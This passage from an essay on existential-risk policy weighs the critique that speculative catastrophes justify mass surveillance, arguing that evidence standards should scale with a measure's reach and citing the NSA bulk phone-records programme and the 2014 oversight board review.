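Some critics go further and argue that imagined threats are used to justify surveillance. Hobson and Corry make this objection to Bostrom's plan to watch everyone all the time. People would lose privacy as soon as the surveillance began. Yet a catastrophe that has never happened is a convenient reason for new powers, because no evidence can refute the threat. Officials can credit the surveillance if no attack comes and ask for more if one does.

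The criticism is right about the incentive, but it would rule out preparations that later proved necessary. Societies cannot wait for the first engineered pandemic before they screen DNA orders. Instead, the evidence required for a defence should depend on whom it affects. A system that reads the whole population's messages needs much stronger evidence that it works than gene-synthesis screening, which affects only the few buyers of an unusual product.

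Governments can collect that evidence, and it has sometimes shown little benefit. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an official watchdog with access to secret files, examined whether the programme had produced results. It reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.
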